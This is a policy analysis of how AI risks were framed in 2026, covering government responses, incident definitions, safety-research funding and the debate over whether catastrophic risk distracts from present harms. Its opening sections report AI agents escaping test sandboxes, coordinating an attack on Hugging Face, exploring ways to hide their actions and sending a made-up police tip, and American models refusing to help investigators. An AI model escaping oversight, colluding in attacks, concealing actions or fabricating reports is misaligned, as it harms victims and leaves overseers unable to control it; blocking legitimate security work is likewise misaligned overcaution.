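In a review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). The reviewers also found agents exploring ways to conceal their actions. OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations.

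According to CyberScoop's summary of their letter, the senators complained that the administration had been too passive about OpenAI's escaped models after overstepping with Anthropic. The Commerce Department had shut down two Anthropic models over a jailbreak, but the administration took no comparable action against OpenAI after an actual attack. The risk category may explain the difference, since an export control is of little use when no foreigner has received anything. Another possible explanation is political, because the administration disliked Anthropic.

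Safeguards meant to keep hackers from misusing AI models also hindered the investigation of the attack. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Their developers had trained them to refuse people who might be hackers, and a security team examining a break-in asks many of the same questions.

At a Senate hearing in July, the Democrat Maria Cantwell called the case a "complex cyberattack" and turned to biological weapons in her next sentence. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records her asking for federal tests by experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security. A biologist could test whether a model helps with a pathogen, but that test would not show whether the model exceeds its instructions. Cantwell seems to have chosen the experts the government already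 employed.

Ten House members from both parties used the phrase "warning shots" in a letter of 15 September. They objected to risky testing and to companies choosing which incidents to report, so they wanted monitoring and independent oversight. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes that the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. The day before the letter, Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax".

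The clearest change of label came from campaigners. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the government to screen models for their ability to help with cyber-attacks and weapons. On 16 September it joined a coalition letter (ARI, 2026) complaining of "loss-of-control incidents" and calling for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The coalition included groups that had worried about loss of control for years, and their influence may partly explain the new wording. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, also used the language of consumer protection, accusing companies of "releasing products that endanger users".

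| Who | How they described the problem | Remedy it implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly missing measures to detect misalignment; later work filed under "Security" | Better monitoring and containment |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents coordinating and hiding their actions | Tests of how agents behave |
| Cantwell, July | A cyber-attack | Federal testing by security experts |
| Ten House members | "Warning shots" from risky tests | Independent oversight and disclosure |
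| ARI's coalition | Loss of control, and unsafe products | Binding standards and audits |
| UK AI Security Institute, November | Capabilities outrunning human oversight | Research on control, attention from ministers |
| Agence France-Presse | AI systems "going rogue" | None in particular |

Most of these descriptions are compatible, and several people used more than one, but they lead people to fix different faults. A network engineer would close the route the agents used, while an alignment researcher would expect the agents to look for another route and would ask why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had ordered.

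### The accord, the task force and China

Trump argued that existing law enforcement could deal with bad actors who misuse AI, according to Agence France-Presse in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). This position largely left out dangers that arise without anyone misusing AI. At the end of September, technology executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". Such an accord can cover loss of control, but it lets each company decide what counts as loss of control.

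In the same month, Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. They wanted guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is much less than agreeing on common standards.

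On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

Ferguson represented consumer protection in the group, but the group's stated purpose was to keep America ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

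CISA, the agency that helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend their networks, was "nowhere to be seen" in the new project, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. It kept other AI work, including its part in the June order. Its absence from the project is odd if the government saw the summer's events mainly as cyber-attacks. It suggests that the White House had a third category in mind, national competition, for which an intelligence chief is a more natural choice than a civilian cyber-defence agency.

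Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton on 13 October. They began with incidents of models "escaping sandboxes, bypassing safeguards, evading monitoring", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. (A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software.) They asked for faster standards, independent tests for "serious national security risks", and enough money and expertise for the testing centre, by then called CAISSI.

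The two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counted about 30 accounts that four developers had disclosed between July and October, and estimated that the total was above 80. The senators were probably counting every unexpected action and the developers only the serious cases. Until October, no government agency had published a definition that could settle what to count.

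### A definition of "control incident"

NIST, NSA and CISA published that definition on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their voluntary guidance for developers whose agents exceed their instructions. In a *control incident*, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach limits its operator had set to define its task or keep people in charge. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

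NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. The target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information, whereas the source of a control incident is an AI system. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent that moved money or operated machinery without permission could cause a control incident without any hacking. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that nobody had noticed for 72 days. The tip involved no intrusion that a cyber-defence team could have detected.

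The definition also excludes cases where an outsider plants instructions for the agent or tampers with the model. The agencies count such an agent as instructed, so they classify the same damage differently when a person is to blame. The incident manual's distinction resembles the one Deborah Stone draws between intentional and accidental causes.

Most of the practices come from network security, but one probably wouldn't occur to an ordinary security team. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an incident happens during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. This matters because a model in training, unlike a hacked server, might learn from the repair.

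This work had begun before the break-in. At NIST's workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described the task as adding AI to existing incident response plans. By then, according to TechTarget, CISA, the NSA and allied agencies had also issued guidance that listed "behavioral misalignment" among the security risks of AI agents. In John Kingdon's terms, cyber incident specialists had a solution ready when the policy window opened, which helps explain why the definition appeared in a cybersecurity document.

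### November's return to cyber defence

NIST's report on the May workshop, published on 2 November, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions is only a possibility, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

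Three days later the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to combat misuse by foreign states, organised criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes plans to coordinate investigations and recommend enforcement priorities. Prosecutors need a defendant, so when an agent acts without instructions, they can bring a case only if they can show that a person or company broke the law.

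Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on 17 November. Five weeks earlier, their first concern had been models escaping control. Now they led with old flaws that AI had uncovered in PHP, software behind millions of websites, and with attacks on companies in Japan. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they proposed a national challenge to find and repair vulnerable software. Agents that exceed their instructions came second. The senators treated them mainly as a fault in the tools that defenders would use, and proposed security standards led by NIST as the remedy. The PHP flaws were serious and AI had uncovered them only the month before, so the senators had good reason to put cyber defence first. But the shift also shows how easily the discussion returned to the older category of cybersecurity.

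### Did loss of control gain an owner, a budget or a legal duty?

In the United States, loss of control became partly a government responsibility. Developers can report control incidents to CAISSI and to an AI security centre at the NSA, but neither can require it. Existing law already requires developers to report some cybersecurity incidents, and the October guidance calls for them to share details of control incidents voluntarily after they have met those obligations. OpenAI's attack on another company's network could therefore fall under existing reporting rules, while a false tip to the police might not. National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, which could give them some legal force without a new law.

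The senators' request for money had produced no visible result by the end of November, when CAISI's regular budget was still $10 million. A House bill would raise it to $20 million, the most that committee rules allowed. Transformer reported in July that a draft proposing $100 million had almost no chance in this Congress.

Legal duties over loss of control existed mainly where lawmakers or officials had named it as a risk category before the break-ins. California's SB 53 already covered models that escape control, and the EU's code of practice required developers to assess that risk. The EU AI Office sent formal questions to developers within weeks of the summer's incidents. British ministers had no such powers, but their institute had staff working on control and raised the subject with the prime minister under that name in a November letter. In Washington, where the testing centre's mandate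 mentioned only cyber, biological and chemical risks, the same incidents led to voluntary guidance.

The Trump administration opposed any new AI regulation, so it might have produced only guidance even if CAISI had included a department for loss of control. The cyber label also had advantages, because security engineers know how to contain an intruder, and many of their methods work whether the intruder is a person or an agent. These methods are weakest when an agent does harm through access it is allowed to have. Unless NIST writes its Part B, the main federal guide to incidents will be little help in such cases.

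## Did framing move research money and research attention?

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, doubled its spending on the subject in 2025, the year the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for biosecurity and for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people).

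| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | Biosecurity divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 0.18 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 0.19 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion, expected for the whole year | Over $150 million, by September | Not comparable |

The 2026 figures would give a ratio of 0.15, but they compare part of a year's biosecurity grants with a forecast for a full year of AI grants.

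In 2023 AI developers accepted the case for putting biology first. If that case had still been drawing money towards biological risk, the ratio should have risen. It barely moved, which suggests that the funder decided to spend more on everything. But two years of data are weak evidence, and framing could also have raised spending on both areas equally. A single grant can also now change the ratio. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, almost as much as its AI total for 2024.

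The biosecurity grants are not all about AI either. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons (*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*). But the topics in its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* include clean air and protective equipment, which would help just as much in a natural pandemic.

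### Timelines and donors

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for spending more. Its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, because models have improved quickly, coding agents have become useful and AI companies' revenues have risen sharply. They also expect new donors to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wants to build them up before the new donors' money arrives.

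Neither reason depends on how anyone classifies the risks. Coefficient was also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, which a new way of describing AI risk would hardly explain. Other funders were growing too. Manifund, an online grants platform, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Longview Philanthropy's AI safety funding will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $200 million in 2026, and Schmidt Sciences' from $10 million to $20 million. These figures are often best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another.

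Government attention doesn't explain the growth well. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that politicians had shown less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and that opponents of regulation had become better organised. He nevertheless concluded that Coefficient had been spending too slowly on technical research. He blamed the slow pace on trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

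Framing probably mattered more at the beginning. The organisation had funded work on AI risk since 2015, when few other philanthropists did and there was little evidence from actual models. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. That early belief gave the organisation a reason to hire AI specialists, who later had reason to spend far more because AI was progressing rapidly.

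Even a funder that accepts a category can neglect it if nobody is in charge of it. Berger admits that work on preventing the theft of AI models "hasn't had a clear internal owner in recent years", although his organisation had recognised its importance early. Staff time was still the main limit on its growth in 2026.

### Half the money or two thirds?

Totals can hide large shifts between categories. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts $28 million for technical AI safety among the 2024 grants in the public database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Of that money, 68 per cent was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. Excluding grants for these tests, technical funding fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024.

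The post classified most grants by their names alone, and the database was incomplete. Berger gives larger totals for 2024, with roughly $50 million for technical safety research, including about $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents. On those figures, other technical work received more than twice what the post had projected. Benchmarks received about half of the money rather than two thirds, but the shift towards testing still looks real.

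### Calls that name their subject

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals that Open Philanthropy opened in late 2023. A call is better evidence of framing than an annual grant total, because the funder must name the category before it sees any proposals.

In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that measured how close AI agents were to doing consequential work, such as the tasks of a well-paid profession. It welcomed tests of whether agents could replace workers. It ruled out proposals to measure fairness or ethics, even in agents, but also proposals on alignment and on whether models refuse harmful requests. It favoured measuring what agents can do over studying how they behave, which isn't simply a preference for catastrophic risks over present harms.

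Open Philanthropy issued a call for benchmarks of AI's abilities and a companion call for studies and forecasts of AI's effects in the real world. The benchmarks call closed after $25 million in grants and the companion call after $2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*. Donor wealth and progress in AI can't easily explain the difference, since the same funder made both calls at about the same time. The quality of the proposals or their cost might explain it, since testing agents takes a lot of computing power.

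The benchmarks call also drew in researchers from outside AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $1.7 million to the Center for Open Science, which is best known for studying whether scientific findings can be reproduced. The centre would use the money to test how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. It might have built such a benchmark anyway, but the call gave it a reason to propose one.

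In its next big call, the *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million and listed 21 areas of technical safety research. It marked eight as favourites, including experiments on whether models pretend to be aligned during training. Three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, had to meet a higher standard. Researchers could propose something outside the list, but proposals on it had priority. Staff acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking by importance. As in the AI developers' safety teams, experts who were already there helped to choose the categories, which then influenced who got money.

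Researchers with several funders may depend less on any one funder's list of topics. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main backers, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by AI developers. FAR.AI planned to work on robustness and deception, both close to topics on Coefficient's list, but it had studied robustness since its founding in 2022. The overlap could mean that Coefficient chose FAR.AI's topics, or that it listed topics that groups like FAR.AI already studied.

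By 2026, Coefficient Giving was also using catastrophic risk as an entry requirement. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January, covered policy, law and international coordination, but only for work to reduce catastrophic risks. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, the project automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The filter would therefore reject a proposal to audit hiring tools for bias before anyone had considered its merits. A private foundation is entitled to specialise, but few other funders of AI research have as much money.

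#### When the money ignored the plan

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, is a counter-example. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million in grants. Judging by the recipients' websites, roughly $29 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. For 2026 SFF divided its main round into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. It expected the Freedom track to distribute $2–4 million, but that track ended up with $31.2 million, more than twice as much as the Main track.

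What happened to these tracks shows that a preset division can matter little once evaluators and donors start choosing, though the tracks are not strictly risk categories. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, joined the round and provided $29 million of the $63 million recommended. His money explains most of the growth in the total, but not why so much of it went to one track.

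Events also created new categories. A clear case is the AI company Mercor, which offered $5 million for safety research and listed "sandbox escape" among its interests after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests in the summer of 2026. SFF announced a prize of $5–20 million for AI laboratories that start inspecting each other for similar dangers.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has named its categories but published little about its spending on them. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of models and AI's impact on young people. The first two are also main categories in OpenAI's own framework. The interest in young people is newer, and may be partly a response to the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. By 1 November the foundation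 had not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

### Research on deployed AI

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research and sorted them into eight types. For most comparisons, they credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

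The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The companies' choices have more influence because other researchers cite their work more often, an average of 78 times per generative AI paper, compared with 22 for papers from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasive". They found such words in 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which were not about safety. The companies' 4 per cent looks larger beside their total for safety and reliability research of every kind, which was only 16 per cent.

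The paper's counts show a more interesting pattern when converted into shares of each group's output:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
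| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to errors as universities did. Commercial incentives could explain this, since errors annoy customers. But universities, which had no chatbot to sell, neglected persuasion and flattery just as much. No paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The keyword search probably missed many relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as their medical terms, so a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses would not have counted. They also left out system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of new models, and couldn't count research that companies kept private. Google DeepMind in particular may have started publishing less for competitive reasons.

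#### Ideology, profit or missing data?

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with existential catastrophe that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They note that OpenAI's early research covered problems that arise after release, and that the company later turned towards existential risks and profitable products. Because both changes happened together, a count of papers can't show which one displaced the earlier research. Some alignment research serves both purposes, because a model that follows instructions is safer and easier to sell.

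They also point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their products. Better access would help outside researchers, and Strauss and colleagues propose giving it to vetted academics and auditors, with legal protection for companies that share data. But missing data can't explain why the companies, which have the records, published a smaller share of work on these subjects than the universities did. Incentives explain that better, since a company that publishes evidence of harm may help someone sue it.

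### Eleven approaches at three companies

An earlier count used a much narrower definition of safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) included only technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. It therefore excluded bias and most problems of deployed products. Two careful studies of "safety research" can report different gaps simply because they define safety differently.

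Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the best fit among 11 approaches:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability, or explaining a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
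| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Interactions between many AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The study leaves out unpublished work. Its first version also missed some relevant papers because of a coding error, and Delaney and colleagues later added them. To account for research that companies may keep secret, they also asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback, the largest group in the study, makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer.

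Dangerous-capability tests accounted for 11 per cent of these papers, yet Open Philanthropy spent about half of its technical safety money on benchmarks in 2024. The funder may have been filling a gap the companies left. The companies may also have been running such tests without writing papers about them.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on safety by design, deliberately misaligned models and interactions between AI systems. They hoped that governments and philanthropists would use their findings to avoid duplicating company research. Philanthropists later funded work on some of the gaps in their table. Open Philanthropy made methods for controlling untrusted models one of its favourite topics in 2025, and Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a pioneer of that work.

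In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others offered up to $10 million for research on interactions between AI systems. Applications closed in early August, less than a month after OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, so the funders had probably chosen the topic before the attack. Manifund found no announced winners by November. None of this shows that funders acted on the 2024 study, since researchers had argued for both subjects independently of it.

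### How to isolate the effect of a frame

Past spending can't settle the question, because models improved, donors grew richer and companies acquired new products in the same years that the categories changed. A funder could hold these things constant with an experiment:

1. Write two versions of a call for research on serious harm from AI. They are identical, except that one names persuasion as an example.
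2. Send each researcher on a large mailing list one version, chosen at random.
3. Have reviewers score the proposals without knowing which version the applicants saw, and pay for the winners from one budget.
4. Compare how many proposals, how much money and, two years later, how many papers on persuasion each version produced.

Both groups would apply in the same month for the same money, so neither new models nor richer donors could explain a difference between them. Random assignment would also spread company employees and people with access to data evenly between the groups.

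The experiment would need a lot of applicants. Suppose that 4 per cent of proposals concern persuasion when the call doesn't mention it, and that naming it doubles the share to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, the funder would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.08-0.04)^2} \approx 550$$

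proposals for each version. That is feasible. A $1 million round by the website grantmaking.ai attracted 581 applications in 2026, so two rounds of that size would be enough.

A separate experiment could test whether a proposal's risk label changes how much money reviewers award it. A funder could show different reviewers the same proposal with different labels. For example, a proposal to check whether a hospital's AI agent exceeds its instructions could reasonably be labeled "loss of control" or "patient safety". SFF already gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each to approve quick grants, so the experiment could use real grant decisions. Applicants would have to agree to both labels beforehand.

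Some researchers would hear about the other version of the call from colleagues, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The experiments also would not measure any influence that framing had on the donors themselves. Tallinn and Moskovitz decided years ago to fund work on AI risk, and no one can rerun those decisions with a different description of the problem.

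## Does attention to catastrophic risk take attention from present harms?

Many researchers who study bias and other documented harms of AI think that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from their work. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "Distraction Argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Surveys have found little sign of such an effect on public opinion, but they can't measure any effect on ministers' time or departmental budgets, where it would matter most.

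### The displacement argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nature's editors objected the next month in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told them that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

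Other critics have described how the displacement might work. According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial next to human annihilation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a small early lead for one subject could grow. An opinion piece in Scientific American accuses corporate laboratories of using research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The laboratories would have a motive, since a rule about a future model costs a company less today than a duty to test its current products for bias.

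The argument that catastrophic risk takes attention from present harms is strongest when it holds even if catastrophic risks are real. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can still accept that officials have limited time, that companies prefer distant problems, and that people AI has already harmed will therefore wait longer for attention.

### Price's reply

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answered the editors with a principle that he calls "big bang, low bar". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the simplest version of this reasoning, a precaution that costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ is worth taking if the probability $p$ of the loss satisfies

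$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

As the possible loss grows, the probability needed to justify the precaution falls.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk per flight is

$$\frac{3}{100{,}000 \times 365} \approx \frac{1}{12 \text{ million}}.$$

He rounds this to one in 10 million and treats it as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Some experts estimate that the actual risk is far higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent.

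Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. A common objection is that anybody could then block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price thinks this objection is reasonable when the probabilities are tiny, but says that those claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

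Price's reply works well against the editors' dismissal of existential risk as "fearmongering", but less well against the displacement argument, because a low bar only determines which dangers deserve some attention. How to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and a harm that is already happening depends on how much an extra pound would reduce each. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, and recommends a research community that works on both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both.

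### Four kinds of attention

People who argue about displacement often use "attention" for four different things.

| | Is the total fixed? | What displacement would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | No, people can worry more about everything | People who read about extinction rate bias as less serious |
| News coverage | Roughly, on a given day | Fewer articles on bias when extinction is in the news |
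| Legislative time | Yes, within a session | Bills on bias wait while lawmakers debate frontier models |
| Money | Within one year's budget | A funder cuts grants on bias to pay for work on catastrophes |

A finding about one kind of attention is weak evidence about other kinds. For example, voters could still worry about losing their jobs while a minister spends the week preparing a summit on bioweapons.

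### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much impact they would have. Only the June experiment asked all three questions.

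The headlines about existential risk had the expected effect on their own subject. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
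| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

These P values are adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only clear effect was that people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harm, which counts against the displacement argument.

The fall of 0.42 in the impact rating is weak evidence of displacement. Talk of annihilation could produce such a fall by making other problems seem minor, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

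Some commentators have overstated what this study shows. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her participants read a few headlines once, which is very different from reading years of news coverage.

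Campaigners' experience also suggests that warnings about extinction do little to crowd out other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, write that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They found that messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raise public concern more.

### News coverage

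Existential risk takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles reporting negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with the categories of *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, which had none for existential risk, so they added one.

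| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk did. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists focus on tangible social harms more than academic papers do.

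The percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and in a check of 1,060 summaries it put 14.6 per cent in a clearly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the selected articles, many of which were behind paywalls. More importantly, a total covering almost three years cannot show whether coverage of bias fell in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines. Researchers could test this by counting articles on bias each week before and after the May 2023 statement.

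### Bills and laws

American state legislators have mostly worked on present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted that year's state bills by subject. AI safety made up 5.4 per cent and frontier models 2.9 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for automated decisions and other high-risk uses and 9.6 per cent for employment.

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 AI laws enacted that year, 67 of which restricted deepfakes. In 2026 attention moved to chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills and that at least a dozen became law, more than in any other AI category.

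NYU CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) found that states were moving away from rules on algorithmic discrimination and towards narrower laws. If other subjects replaced discrimination, the most likely are deepfakes and chatbots, which also involve present harms. Fear of extinction had little to do with Colorado's retreat from its discrimination law.

However, a count of bills doesn't measure how much time legislators spend on each one. MultiState lists the safety laws in California and New York among the most high-profile of 2025. A single contested law on frontier models may take more of a governor's time than ten uncontroversial laws on deepfakes.

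### Money and researchers

Large grants for catastrophic risk have not clearly taken money from work on present harms, because the two often have different donors. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety doubled in 2025, but showing displacement would require finding a donor who had switched from present harms to catastrophic risk. There is some evidence that funding for present harms has grown too. On the first day of the 2023 Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Earlier that year, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years.

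Researchers are also divided between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher. They would have expected 21.5 per cent if the labels had been random.

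The divide may be less deep than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords and found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Their study also excludes citations, so it can't show whether the two groups read each other's work.

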